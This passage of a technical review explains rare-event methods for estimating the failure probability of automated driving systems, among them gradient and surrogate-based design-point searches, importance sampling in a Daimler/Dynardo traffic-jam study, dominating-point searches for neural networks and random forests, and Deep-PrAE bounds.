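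Second derivatives are more sensitive to noise than gradients because they are computed from the difference of two differences. Noise can add an error of up to 4ε/h². At the step that is best for the gradient, this error equals M, so the computed curvature could be zero or twice the true value. Reducing the error to 10% requires a step of 0.87 standard deviations. A step that wide works here because G is exactly quadratic, but in a real scenario it may cross a trigger.

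Some safety measures add noise of their own. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, the original definition of the BTN requires a numerical solver that is not guaranteed to converge, so the study uses a modified version. A solver that stops after different numbers of iterations in neighbouring runs can make a finite difference inaccurate, even if each answer is accurate enough for a pass/fail decision.

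### Differentiating the simulator

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to every operation in the simulation program. In reverse mode, one forward run and one backward pass give the derivatives of g with respect to all the inputs, so the computing time hardly depends on the number of inputs. Dawson and Fan report that computing gradients typically made their programs take two to three times as long. Their largest problem has 1,280 uncertain inputs, so computing one gradient by finite differences would take 1,281 runs.

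Everything between the inputs and g must be differentiable, including the vehicle dynamics, the behaviour of other traffic, the sensor model, the controller and the margin. A supplier's braking software that runs only as a compiled program does not meet this requirement. If the controller is a network that takes camera images, the renderer must be differentiable too.

Even then, the derivative can be misleading. Suppose the car in the braking example brakes at the first time step when TTC is below 2 s, instead of after a fixed 0.5 s. If the starting gap is longer, the car brakes later, so the starting gap has no overall effect on the final gap. But a few extra centimetres usually don't change the time step at which braking starts, so they carry over in full to the final gap. Automatic differentiation therefore gives a slope of 1, although the overall trend is 0.

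The graph of the final gap is a sawtooth. With time steps of 0.05 s and a closing speed of 15 m/s, it rises with slope 1 and drops by 0.75 m each time braking moves to the next time step. Finite differences with a step of several metres would come much closer to the trend. It would be better for the simulator to calculate exactly when TTC crosses 2 s and to differentiate that time as well.

Clipping removes gradient information. If a network commands more than full braking, the simulator limits the command to the maximum, so small changes in the command have no effect and the derivative through the network is zero for those time steps. That derivative is correct, but it doesn't show how much weaker the command would have to be before the car hits something. Full braking, and therefore this loss of information, is most likely in emergencies.

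Long simulations can make gradients extremely large or small, because the chain rule multiplies one factor per time step. A 10-second run with steps of 0.05 s has 200 factors. If each step enlarges a small disturbance by 5%, the product is about 17,000, and if each step shrinks it by 5%, the product is about 0.00004. A very large gradient may be exact, but the tangent plane is accurate only very close to the point of tangency, and full search steps will overshoot.

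Second derivatives raise a separate problem for many neural networks. The common ReLU activation returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so a network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero inside each linear piece and undefined where the pieces meet. If g is the output of such a network, automatic differentiation gives zero curvature and SORM returns the FORM estimate. In closed loop, the vehicle dynamics still contribute curvature, but the network does not.

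The boundary may still bend considerably from piece to piece. A ReLU network that reproduced the braking margin to within a millimetre would have almost the same failure probability, 4.99 × 10⁻⁴, but SORM would return about 4.76 × 10⁻⁴. This error is small, but it would be a factor of almost 13 with ten curved directions like those in the earlier SORM example. To capture the bending, an analyst can replace the ReLUs with a smooth function or fit a quadratic to runs spread widely enough to cover many pieces.

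### Sampling likely failures through a differentiable simulator

Dawson and Fan used simulator gradients to find likely failures and then to adjust the design against them. Their method requires a simulator and a cost function J that a program can differentiate almost everywhere, and uncertain inputs that are continuous with known densities. J is high when the system does badly. For a given design, they sample the uncertain inputs y from a density proportional to

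p(y) × exp(J(y))

where p is the ordinary density of y. Inputs that are both likely and damaging therefore come up most often. The sampler takes a step along the gradient of the logarithm of this density, adds Gaussian noise, and then accepts or rejects the move. Several chains run in parallel from different starting points, so that they can settle on different failures. The method alternates between sampling failures for the current best design and sampling new designs against the current failures.

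They tested it on five kinds of system, none of them a road vehicle:

| System | Design parameters | Uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Robots searching for hidden robots | 60 or 120 | 100 or 200 |
| Drones flying in formation in wind | 30 or 100 | 1,280 |
| Power grid with line outages | 32 or 98 | 20 or 80 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | about 1,800 | 5 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | about 1,200 | 7 |

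In the last two, most or all of the design parameters are the weights of a neural network.

Dawson and Fan tested whether the predicted failures covered the real ones by comparing them with 100,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs. They also tried two alternatives to their sampling method, optimizing the design over random inputs and running plain gradient descent on both design and failures. On the formation and power-grid problems, both alternatives made it appear that the design had no failures left, but the random draws showed a long tail of them. Only the sampling method predicted the worst cases accurately.

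The version without gradients did so too, so the better coverage came from sampling, not differentiation. Gradients mainly made the method converge faster, by more than a factor of two according to Dawson and Fan. But each gradient-based run took two to three times as long, so halving the number of iterations would save no computing time. They found a larger advantage on the higher-dimensional problems, enough to make up for the extra time.

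The samples do not give a failure probability, because the density has no boundary between safe and failed. The scale of J determines how far the density shifts towards failure. In the braking example, with J = −G, the density peaks at a run with 14 m to spare. With J = −3G, it peaks at a crash in which the gap is 17 m too short. The peak coincides with the design point only for J = −2.04G, and an analyst would have to know the design point to choose that factor. Estimating the probability requires a further step, such as the one in neural bridge sampling.

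The F-16 problem is almost ready to use as a test for FORM. It has five independent normal inputs (altitude, roll, pitch and two rotation rates), a simulator that supports automatic differentiation and a neural controller in the loop. Dawson and Fan give an empirical crash threshold, J = 15, but didn't compute a reliability index or a failure probability. The simulation also stops early if the aircraft leaves the range in which its aerodynamic model is accurate, which could make J jump.

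### Gradients of a surrogate

A surrogate model needs only completed runs from the simulator. The analyst fits a smooth function to them and differentiates that function with almost no computation. Kriging, a common choice, interpolates between the runs and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions at untested points. An adaptive version uses that uncertainty to choose the next run, typically where the sign of g is most uncertain. *Towards Affordable On-track Testing for Autonomous Vehicle* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2017) proposed an adaptive scheme of this kind for lane changes, to reduce the number of simulations or track tests.

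*Collision-Avoidance Reliability Analysis of Automated Vehicle Based on Adaptive Surrogate Modeling* (2019) uses adaptive Kriging to estimate how reliably an in-house controller avoids a collision when a car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking approaches an obstacle. The input distribution is a Gaussian mixture copula, which can represent complicated correlations between the variables. It is fitted to a large set of real driving data from the US Department of Transportation's Safety Pilot Model Deployment. The abstract describes the method as efficient and accurate but gives no run count or error against Monte Carlo, so it is weak evidence for how much computation Kriging saves.

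The surrogate's accuracy matters most at the failure boundary. In the braking example, a surrogate error of 0.5 m near the design point is only 2% of the median margin, but it shifts the reliability index by 0.06, which makes the failure probability about 24% too high or 20% too low. Smooth gradients and a tightly converged search do not reduce this error.

*Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* warns that most surrogate methods break down completely when the output is discontinuous. If the output jumps where emergency braking triggers, a smooth function fitted across that point turns the jump into a slope, and a search can follow the slope to a design point where the car is actually safe. One extra simulator run at the reported design point would expose this error, because the limit-state function g should be close to zero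 there. It would not reveal a failure region where the surrogate had no training runs.

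## Design-point sampling in a traffic-jam scenario

Maximilian Rasch and Paul Tobe Ubben of the car maker Daimler, with Thomas Most, Veit Bayer and Roland Niemeier of the software firm Dynardo, carried out the most direct application of these methods to automated driving. They used a surrogate model to find design points in a motorway scenario and then sampled around them. Their estimates on the surrogate matched brute-force Monte Carlo, but they found a much larger failure probability on the real simulator than on the surrogate.

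Most (2019) outlined the procedure in *Safety Assessment and Uncertainty Quantification of Automated Driver Assistance Systems*, presented at a congress of NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation. The fullest account is the case study by Ansys, which sells Dynardo's optiSLang software. Most and four colleagues presented a version at a 2023 conference in Dublin on statistics and probability in civil engineering. Most's staff page at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, *Dr.-Ing. habil. Thomas Most*, also lists a 2023 journal article by the same five engineers.

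### The scenario and the software under test

A car follows a lead vehicle towards the end of a traffic jam on a motorway. The lead vehicle changes lane, and the car has to detect the last vehicle of the jam and brake in time. The later the lead vehicle changes lane, the less distance the car has left for braking.

In the study, the real driver assistance code from the car's electronic control unit runs in a software-in-the-loop simulation. A virtual environment generates the sensor signals and vehicle data that the code would receive on the road, and the code sends its commands back to a model of the vehicle. This tests the product itself instead of a simplified model of it, but such code does not normally supply derivatives.

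The scenario has 12 uncertain parameters. Nine are continuous, including the speeds of the lead vehicle and the end of the jam, the lead vehicle's deceleration, the moment it pulls out, and the offsets of the lead vehicle and the jam within their lanes. The other three are discrete: the number of lanes, the class of the lead vehicle, and the direction it pulls out. Ansys describes taking the distributions from measured traffic and from the database of PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving. It also warns that assumptions about the type, scatter and correlation of the inputs strongly influence the estimated failure rate.

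The limit-state function is the time-to-collision (TTC) minus a chosen limit. The team tried several limits and reported the most detailed results for 0.5 s. In the earlier braking example, a car with a minimum TTC of 0.5 s ends up 94 cm short of the vehicle ahead, so the estimated probability includes very close calls as well as crashes.

TTC suits this scenario better than a cut-in scenario, where some runs have no TTC. In the traffic jam, the car closes on a slow or stationary queue in almost every run, so TTC can nearly always be computed.

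### Why discrete inputs create extra design points

As the earlier truck example showed, a discrete parameter makes the margin jump in standard normal space, even if the margin varies smoothly with every continuous parameter. An invented example shows how such jumps create additional design points. Let u₁ be a continuous input, such as how late the lead vehicle pulls out, and let u₂ determine whether that vehicle is a car or a truck, with trucks (one vehicle in five) above 0.84. Behind a car, a run fails when u₁ exceeds 4. Behind a truck, which hides the jam for longer, it fails when u₁ exceeds 3.5. The failure boundary has two straight pieces with a step between them at u₂ = 0.84.

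The point nearest the origin is (4, 0) on the piece for cars, at a distance of 4, and (3.5, 0.84) on the piece for trucks, at a distance of 3.6. The truck point sits at a corner of the failure set, where the boundary has no tangent plane. Applying the FORM formula there anyway would give Φ(−3.6) = 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The exact probability of failing behind a truck is 0.2 × Φ(−3.5) = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of that, and the total for both classes is 7.2 × 10⁻⁵.

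The distance of such a point also depends on the order in which the analyst lists the vehicle classes, which is arbitrary. Suppose the other 80% of lead vehicles are split evenly between cars and vans, and vans behave like cars. If the order is car, truck, van, trucks occupy the middle interval, from −0.25 to 0.25. The truck design point then moves to (3.5, 0), and the FORM formula gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, even though the traffic is the same.

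Both problems disappear if the search treats each discrete value separately. With the class fixed as truck, only u₁ remains, the reliability index is 3.5, and multiplying Φ(−3.5) by the 20% share of trucks gives the exact answer. The Daimler and Dynardo team did this by running each local search over only the continuous parameters and trying different combinations of the discrete values.

Discrete inputs also increase the number of simulation runs that sampling needs. A normal density centred on the corner at (3.5, 0.84) puts only a quarter of its draws among the truck failures, compared with half for a flat boundary. By the weight formula, estimating the truck contribution to within 10% then takes about 1,060 runs. Simulating only trucks and multiplying the result by 0.2 would take about 390. With three discrete inputs of this kind, all needing their 20% value for failure, sampling at the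 corner would take about 6,300 runs. Ansys also reports that mixing discrete and continuous inputs took extra simulation effort for similar accuracy, even when the limit-state function was continuous in the original parameters.

### Searching from many starting points

The team ran a gradient-based local search many times to find the centres for its sampling density. Each search started from a point supplied by the analyst or taken from an initial random sample, and was used to find the point nearest the origin where the run turns from safe to unsafe. The team used a density criterion to choose the next starting point based on the earlier searches. At the 0.5 s limit, the searches converged to different values of the reliability index and found 20 design points in all.

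The 20 points do not necessarily represent 20 different ways of crashing. Ansys notes that TTC depends almost monotonically on the inputs and is most affected by the speeds of the lead vehicle and the end of the jam. The team therefore expected separate failure regions to come mainly from different combinations of the discrete values. For example, two directions, three road widths and four vehicle classes would make 24 combinations.

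But the team observed the near-monotonic pattern on the surrogate, a smooth function fitted to a thousand runs. Such a function would be unlikely to show a rare fault like the one in the braking example, where the detector misses slow approaches. The pattern is therefore good evidence about ordinary braking behaviour but weak evidence that no other failure region exists.

Ansys goes further and claims that the density criterion ensures that a given number of searches finds the important regions. The braking example shows that this is not true in general, since a search that started close to the second failure region still ended at the first design point. Spreading out the starting points improves the odds of finding every region but does not guarantee it. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) likewise argue that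 traditional methods often rely on a small set of design points and can overlook critical failure modes.

### Sampling around twenty points

Importance sampling around a design point is an old technique. Ansys' *Importance Sampling Using the Design Point (ISPUD)*, a manual page, traces it to Bourgund and Bucher in 1986. Their version uses a single density centred on a single point. The Daimler and Dynardo team extended it to a mixture, with one normal density of unit variance around each design point. If all K centres get an equal share of the draws, the density is

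h(u) = (1/K) Σ φ(u − z_k), for k = 1, …, K

The two-centre density that repaired the braking example is the case K = 2.

Extra centres can increase the number of runs needed. Suppose there are 20 well-separated flat boundaries, all at a distance of 4 from the origin. If they contribute equally to the failure probability, reaching a coefficient of variation of 10% takes about 450 runs, the same number as for a single boundary. If one of them contributes nearly everything, only one draw in 20 is useful, and the same accuracy takes about 10,900 runs. An analyst can avoid most of the extra runs by giving each centre a share of the draws in proportion to its FORM estimate. The FORM estimates don't have to be very accurate, because the weights correct for any choice of shares.

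Sampling continues until the estimated error falls to a target, which was 10% in this study. This protects against stopping too early in the regions the samples reach, but not against missing a region, as the braking example showed.

According to Ansys' *Importance Sampling Procedure Using the Design Points (ISPUD)*, in the current optiSLang manual, the user can add sampling around the median, which would help with this. If the extra draws come from the real distribution and make up a tenth of the 10,000 runs in the braking example, the chance of seeing at least one crash from the detector fault rises from one in 56,000 to 38%. No weight can then exceed 10, so a single hit can no longer produce an absurd estimate, and the true coefficient of variation drops from about 118,000% to about 71%. The estimate is still poor, but the improvement uses only a tenth of the runs. A thousand extra draws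 would almost certainly miss a region with a probability of 10⁻⁶.

### Accuracy on the surrogate and on the simulator

The team first tested the method on a surrogate so that they would have an exact reference. They fitted the surrogate to 1,000 simulator runs and refined it locally in the regions that mattered. It takes so little computation to evaluate that they could use brute-force Monte Carlo on it even for small probabilities.

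They compared three estimates for several TTC limits: Monte Carlo, the mixture around the design points, and adaptive importance sampling, which starts from one sampling density and adjusts it step by step. Ansys calls the agreement "very excellent" and reports that the mixture was the most efficient method, especially for small failure probabilities. The comparison properly tests the search and the sampling with all 12 parameters, including the jumps from the discrete ones, but it does not test whether the surrogate behaves like the real software.

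The team used FORM's search to locate the centres and estimated every failure probability by sampling. Ansys justifies this choice on the grounds that sampling is more accurate for nonlinear limit-state functions. The study did not include FORM among the methods compared and did not use SORM, so it does not show how far Φ(−β), or its curvature-corrected value, would have been from the true probability in this scenario.

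The team then ran both importance-sampling methods on the traffic simulator, where Monte Carlo would have taken too much computation. The two methods agreed very well, and the mixture needed fewer runs. The design-point search used only the surrogate, so the total was 6,000 simulator runs, with 1,000 to build the surrogate and 5,000 for the sampling. With 6,000 runs, Monte Carlo reaches 10% accuracy only for failure probabilities above about 1.6%. For a probability of 10⁻⁶, it would need about 17,000 times as many runs.

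Both methods gave a much larger failure probability than the surrogate did. Ansys does not attribute the difference to a particular cause, but a fairly small error in the surrogate would be enough to produce it. At a reliability index of 4, moving the failure boundary 0.17 standard deviations closer to the origin doubles the failure probability, and moving it 0.58 standard deviations closer multiplies it by ten.

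Sampling on the real simulator corrects an error of this kind with few extra runs. Suppose the surrogate puts a flat boundary at a distance of 4 when it is really at 3.4, so the true probability is about ten times the surrogate's value. Sampling centred on the surrogate's design point needs about 430 real runs for 10% accuracy, compared with about 380 around the correct point. The surrogate only has to point the sampling in roughly the right direction. Ansys concludes that the sampling should always use the direct simulator, which is probably the study's most useful result.

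The correction applies only to regions that are sampled. If the real software also fails in a region that the surrogate smoothed over, a mixture centred on the surrogate's design points could miss it. Agreement with adaptive importance sampling is some reassurance, because that method locates failures by a different procedure. However, according to Ansys, adaptive importance sampling can analyse only one dominant failure region, so the two methods could give similar results while both missing a smaller or more remote region. A Monte Carlo run on the real simulator at a looser TTC limit, where failures are common enough to count, would have tested this more directly.

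The authors' employers also had an interest in the outcome. Dynardo developed the software that automates the method, and Daimler needed a way to argue that its driver assistance systems were safe. These interests make an independent repetition more valuable, but no other group appears to have published one. They are not a reason to reject the results, which include a large surrogate error that is unfavorable to Dynardo, a seller of surrogate models.

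### What happens when the centres are misplaced

Design points from a surrogate will always be somewhat wrong, so the team tested how much the error matters. Again using the surrogate, with the limit at 0.5 s, they searched with an altered limit-state function but sampled with the original. One alteration pushed the sampling centres into the failure region, and another left them in the safe region.

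All the estimates stayed accurate wherever the sampling was centred, and only the number of runs changed. Ansys reports that centres inside the failure region produced more failed runs and reached 10% accuracy sooner than centres on the safe side.

A calculation for a single flat boundary at a distance of 4 shows how far this tolerance extends:

| Distance of the centre from the origin | Share of draws that fail | Runs for 10% accuracy |
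|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2% | 5,270 |
| 3.0 | 16% | 930 |
| 3.5 | 31% | 560 |
| 4.0 | 50% | 450 |
| 4.5 | 69% | 490 |
| 5.0 | 84% | 710 |
| 6.0 | 98% | 3,180 |

An error of half a standard deviation in either direction increases the number of runs needed by at most a quarter, which fits the team's finding that the search need not be precise. But the explanation based on failed runs holds only for small shifts. The best centre for a flat boundary lies about 0.12 standard deviations beyond it. If the centre is moved further into the failure region, almost every draw fails, but more runs are needed because most draws land far beyond the boundary and a few with large weights dominate the estimate. Corners made by discrete inputs favour a somewhat larger shift into the failure region, which may be why the team saw a benefit.

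Changing the limit-state function moves the centres but leaves one near each known region, so the test shows that the method tolerates inaccurate design points. It does not cover missing design points, which the braking example shows can be much worse. A second test with one of the 20 centres deleted would have been just as easy to run on the surrogate.

### Later work at Mercedes-Benz

Daimler's car division, now Mercedes-Benz, later used the approach for a level 3 system, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and the manufacturer takes over responsibility from the driver. Ansys' *Validation of ADAS using Reliability Analysis Methods* (2021), a second case study, covers a cut-in scenario and describes the method as one of the pillars of validation that contribute to certification. It claims that the method needs 1,000 times fewer simulations than Monte Carlo, cuts the time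 by 90%, and gives usable estimates for probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

These figures come from a two-page brochure without supporting data, and they are hard to reconcile. A thousandfold cut in runs would save 99.9% of the simulation time, so the 90% presumably includes other work. The factor must also vary between scenarios, because the number of runs brute force needs grows in inverse proportion to the failure probability, while the number importance sampling needs hardly changes. If importance sampling takes about 6,000 runs, as in the jam study, a factor of 1,000 corresponds to a failure probability of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵.

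Sampling can compute a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but the accuracy of the result then depends almost entirely on the input distributions. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a reliability index of about 6. If one normally distributed input dominates and its true standard deviation is 5% larger than assumed, the index falls to 5.7 and the failure probability is more than five times as high. Few traffic measurements can determine a parameter's standard deviation that precisely, let alone the shape of its tail.

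The brochure also describes using sensitivity analysis on surrogates to reduce the number of parameters. This makes the search easier, but a parameter can have almost no effect in ordinary runs and still cause a failure. If some condition makes the detector fail in one run out of 2,000, a sample of 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of containing no such case. The analysis would then rank the parameter as unimportant, and a later search that leaves it out could not find the failure.

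Kayatas (2021), in *Scenario-based Validation of Automated Driver Assistance Systems using Reliability Analysis Methods*, presented a more complete version of the procedure for Mercedes-Benz. This version uses the Nataf transformation to account for correlations between the parameters, fits neural networks as surrogates, and again samples around several design points. It also replaces a single safety measure such as TTC with a combined criterion to separate safe from unsafe runs more clearly. Kayatas reports that the procedure needed significantly fewer simulations than Monte Carlo.

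All these estimates are conditional on the scenario, so Mercedes-Benz also has to know how often each scenario occurs. *Scenario Identification and Classification* (2024) compares a rule-based method with a trained classifier for finding cut-ins, cut-outs and similar manoeuvres in ten hours of recordings from a German motorway. The rule-based method missed some of the safety-relevant events, and the classifier performed better. An error in scenario frequency is much less damaging than one in the tail of a distribution, because missing a fifth of the events makes the estimated failure rate per hour only a fifth too low.

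### Independent work on similar problems

*Reliability Assessment of Complex Vehicle Scenarios with Subset Simulation* (Sharp, 2020), a thesis at the Technical University of Munich, also applies a structural reliability method to driving. It proposes a framework for validating autonomous driving software in virtual simulation. Subset simulation does not search for design points, so the thesis does not test the multi-start search.

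The German Aerospace Center has published work that is closer in method. In *Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization*, Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues (2025) also run an optimizer first and then sample from a mixture. Their optimizer repeatedly divides the parameter space into smaller cells, most finely where the runs are most critical, and this partition determines where the importance sampling concentrates. They applied the method to a standard mathematical test function and a simulated braking scenario, and report that it took significantly less effort than Monte Carlo.

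They write that they know of no earlier approach that runs an optimization algorithm first and then builds the sampling density from its partition or sampled points. Design-point importance sampling has followed much the same order since 1986, and the Daimler and Dynardo team had applied it to driving six years before their paper, so the two lines of work seem to have developed separately. The partitioning method needs no gradients and assumes little about smoothness, which suits a simulator whose output can jump. But it looks for the most critical runs, whereas a design-point search looks for the most probable failure, and the worst crash in a scenario may be far too unlikely to affect the failure probability.

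## Covering every failure region: dominating points and learned failure sets

The Daimler and Dynardo team found 20 design points in the traffic-jam scenario, but their search could not show that these were all of them. Showing that requires an exact definition of a complete set of points and a search that can prove no point is missing. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) provides both for failure sets described by a neural network or a random forest. To use them on a driving simulator, an analyst must first train such a model to predict which runs fail.

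### Dominating points

Take a failure point a in standard normal space and draw the plane through it at right angles to the line from the origin. The far side of the plane consists of all points u with

a · (u − a) ≥ 0

If a is a design point on a smooth boundary, this is the plane that FORM uses. The point a "covers" everything on the far side of the plane. A set of failure points is a set of dominating points if together they cover every failure point and none can be left out.

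Covering matters because it limits the importance-sampling weights. Suppose the sampling density is an equal mixture of r normal densities, one centred on each dominating point. The weight at u is then at most r · exp(‖a‖²/2 − a·u) for every centre a. If a covers u, then a·u is at least ‖a‖², so

w(u) ≤ r · exp(−‖a‖²/2) ≤ r · exp(−β²/2)

The last step holds because no failure point is closer to the origin than β. In the braking example with the faulty detector, a low-speed crash could have a very large weight because the only centre did not cover it. Adding a second centre fixed this.

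Limiting the weights also limits the number of runs needed. If β = 4 and the failure probability is about Φ(−4), one dominating point needs at most about 960 runs for a coefficient of variation of 10%. A flat boundary needs only 450. The maximum rises in proportion to the number of dominating points, r, so unnecessary points can add many runs.

A convex failure set has exactly one dominating point, its design point. When a failure set has several separate regions, the dominating points are usually the local design points of those regions, excluding any already covered by another.

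A curved boundary can have infinitely many dominating points. In the braking example without the detector fault, the boundary bends slightly towards the origin, so some failures right beside the design point lie on the origin's side of the tangent plane. The design point doesn't cover these failures, and no finite number of other points can cover them all. However, they hold only about 5% of the failure probability, and sampling around the one design point worked well, so the definition is stricter than accurate sampling requires.

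### Finding the points one at a time

Bai and colleagues find the dominating points by repeating one search:

1. Find the failure point nearest the origin.
2. Exclude everything that this point covers.
3. Find the nearest failure point among those that remain, and exclude everything it covers.
4. Stop when no failure point remains.

In the faulty braking example, the first search would return the slightly nearer low-speed crash that the gradient search never found. Excluding the region this crash covers removes every closing speed at which the detector fails, so the second search would return the already known design point. Further searches would find the sliver beside it, one search for each flat piece of the modelled boundary there.

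Each search has to be global, because a local search could miss the nearest point in step 1 or find nothing in step 4 when something remains. Bai and colleagues get a global search by writing the model as a mixed integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables can take only whole-number values.

For a ReLU network, each neuron computes y = max(x, 0). The program replaces this with a binary variable s and four inequalities:

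y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x + M(1 − s), y ≤ M s

Here M is a number larger than any value the neuron's input can reach. The inequalities force y to equal x if s = 1 and to be zero if s = 0. Once every s is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding the nearest failure point is an easy quadratic problem.

A network with 200 ReLUs has 2²⁰⁰ combinations of binary values, far too many to try. Solvers avoid trying most of them by first letting the binary variables take fractional values. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its solution is never farther from the origin than the true one. If the relaxed distance for a group of combinations exceeds the distance to a failure point the solver has already found, the solver can discard the group. When it finishes, it has proved that no failure point is nearer than the best one it found. The number of variables and constraints grows only linearly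 with the number of neurons, but in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially.

A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which compares inputs with thresholds until it reaches a leaf with a fixed value. The mixed integer program has a binary variable for each comparison, such as whether the closing speed is below 18 m/s, and further variables that select one leaf in each tree. Linear constraints make the selected leaves agree with the comparisons. A forest's output is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient search could not start, but the mixed integer search needs no gradients.

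The same technique covers convolution, pooling and normalization layers, but it doesn't extend easily to a controller in closed loop. A network with 200 ReLUs that acts at 200 time steps would need 40,000 binary variables, and a car's equations of motion are generally not piecewise linear. Bai and colleagues study the probability that the network's own output crosses a threshold. They describe this as a first step towards systems that contain a network.

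### What the guarantee covers and how the search performed

Bai and colleagues prove that their estimator is asymptotically optimal. As the failure threshold γ rises and failures become rarer, the mean squared weight divided by p² grows at most polynomially in γ, while the corresponding ratio for brute force grows exponentially. For this result to hold, the inputs must be normal or a mixture of normals, the model must be piecewise linear, and failure must remain possible at every threshold. A random forest has a largest possible output, so strictly it does not meet the last condition. The experiments make failure rarer by shrinking the standard deviation σ of the inputs instead of raising γ.

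The first two experiments used two inputs between 0 and 5, with predictors trained on 2,601 grid points of a known function. Each estimate used 50,000 samples. The baseline was uniform sampling over the input square, not brute-force Monte Carlo. In the first experiment, the forest and the network each had one dominating point. As failures became rarer, the relative error of the forest estimate doubled with the dominating point and grew eightfold with uniform sampling. For the network, it grew fourfold with the dominating point and elevenfold with uniform sampling. At the rarest setting, the error with the dominating point was an eighth of the uniform error for the forest and less than a fifth for the network.

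Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, particularly because it becomes less useful with every added input. But the two methods gave similar estimates, which is a useful check because uniform sampling does not depend on the dominating points.

Since the function is known, the experiment also shows how much the predictors themselves matter:

| Failure boundary | Nearest failure point | Distance | Φ(−distance) |
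|---|---|---|---|
| True function | (3.06, 2.81) | 4.15 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Random forest | (3.05, 2.65) | 4.04 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Neural network | (3.37, 2.61) | 4.26 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The points for the two predictors come from Bai and colleagues. The true point follows from their formula, and the last column assumes σ = 1. By this measure, the forest overstates the failure probability by about 60% and the network understates it by more than a third, even though both were trained on data spaced 0.1 units apart in each direction. The forest's nearest failure point is safe under the true function. A global search ensures that no failure region of the predictor is missed, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the predictor and the real system, which was also the main source of error in the traffic-jam study.

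The second experiment had two separate failure regions, and the search found one point in each. The error of uniform sampling was at first twice that of the dominating-point estimate, and five to six times as large for the rarest failures.

In the third and most realistic experiment, the models classify telescope records of particle showers as gamma rays or background. The data set has 19,020 records, each with ten features. A forest of ten trees classified 85.6% of the test records correctly, and a network with two hidden layers and 20 neurons classified 87% correctly. Bai and colleagues took a record that both models classified correctly, added normal noise to its features, and estimated the probability that the classification would change. The search found 53 dominating points for the forest and 217 for the network.

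With 50,000 samples, the confidence intervals were narrow. Such intervals were worthless in the braking example, where a whole failure region was missing, but they are more trustworthy here because the search had shown that every failure point was covered. An independent brute-force estimate would still have been valuable, at least for the larger noise levels, where it might have been feasible.

### Bounding the failure probability of a black box

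The search for dominating points works on networks and forests but can't run directly on a driving simulator. Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), proposed by Arief and colleagues in 2020, trains a ReLU network to separate failed runs from safe ones, then finds the dominating points of the network's failure set. Its main idea is to make this learned set too large on purpose. If the set contains every true failure, its probability is an upper bound on the true failure probability.

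This requires an assumption that Arief and colleagues call orthogonal monotonicity. The inputs must be arranged so that larger values are more dangerous, and if a run fails, every run with equal or larger values of all inputs must fail too. One safe run then shows that the whole box of runs with equal or smaller values of all inputs is safe. In the braking scenario without the detector fault, if the car stops safely from a closing speed of 15 m/s with a gap of 30 m, it must also be safe at any lower speed with any longer gap.

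The method has two stages:

1. Run the simulator on a first set of samples, preferably with many failures among them. Any rare-event sampler can supply these.
2. Combine the boxes of all the safe runs. Everything outside them might fail.
3. Train the network on all the runs, then adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. A second mixed integer program checks this.
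4. Find the dominating points of the network's failure set, sample around them, and estimate the probability of that set.

The first three steps form the first stage. The safe runs determine the threshold, so the learned set contains unobserved failures as well as observed ones. The last step evaluates only the network, so it needs no further simulator runs. A lower bound uses the observed failures instead, since every run more dangerous than an observed failure also fails.

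The network improves efficiency by smoothing the boundary of the learned failure set, which reduces the number of dominating points. An analyst could instead use the region outside the boxes directly, an approach Arief and colleagues call the lazy learner, but that region's jagged boundary has a dominating point at nearly every corner.

If the failure set is monotone, the inputs are normal and the learned set meets some technical conditions, the estimate is unlikely to fall more than a chosen percentage below the true probability p. The required number of samples grows only polynomially in log(1/p). A poorly trained network makes the bound looser but doesn't invalidate it. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to other light-tailed distributions by replacing half the squared distance from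 the origin with the corresponding rate function from large-deviations theory.

A learned component can easily break the monotonicity assumption. With the faulty detector, the car crashes at 8 m/s with a gap of 60 m, even though it stops safely from 15 m/s with a gap of 30 m. Based on the safe run, the method would wrongly classify almost the entire low-speed region as safe. Unless the first-stage samples included a low-speed crash, the supposed upper bound could be about half the true failure probability. The guarantee therefore holds only if the detector has no fault of this kind, which is the kind an analyst most needs to find.

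### Tests of Deep-PrAE

Arief and colleagues first tested Deep-PrAE on an artificial problem with two inputs and two dominating points. At one setting, the reference probability was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, estimated from 50,000 samples around the known dominating points. This is far smaller than any probability relevant to road safety. Deep-PrAE used 10,000 samples in its first stage and 20,000 in its second.

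The upper and lower bounds enclosed the reference value in every case. The lazy learner's upper bound was also valid but up to 100 times looser. In the illustrated setting, the lazy learner had 64 dominating points, compared with two for the network.

Two common samplers did worse. The cross-entropy method fits a sampling density to failures in steps, starting from an easier threshold. With a single normal density, it found only one failure region and underestimated the probability by about 50%, although its estimated relative error was below 5% at most settings. Adaptive multilevel splitting, a form of subset simulation, underestimated the probability by 30–40%. The cross-entropy method performed well with a mixture of two normal densities, but choosing two requires knowing how many regions there are.

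The driving test simulates a car following a human driver for 60 seconds. The lead driver randomly changes acceleration every four seconds, which gives 15 normally distributed inputs. The following car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that computes acceleration from speed, gap and closing speed, rather than a learned controller. A run fails if the gap falls below zero. The parameter γ sets the following car's maximum braking at 2γ m/s², so crashes become rarer as γ increases. At γ = 1, the car can brake at only 2 m/s², compared with 7.5 m/s² in the earlier braking example.

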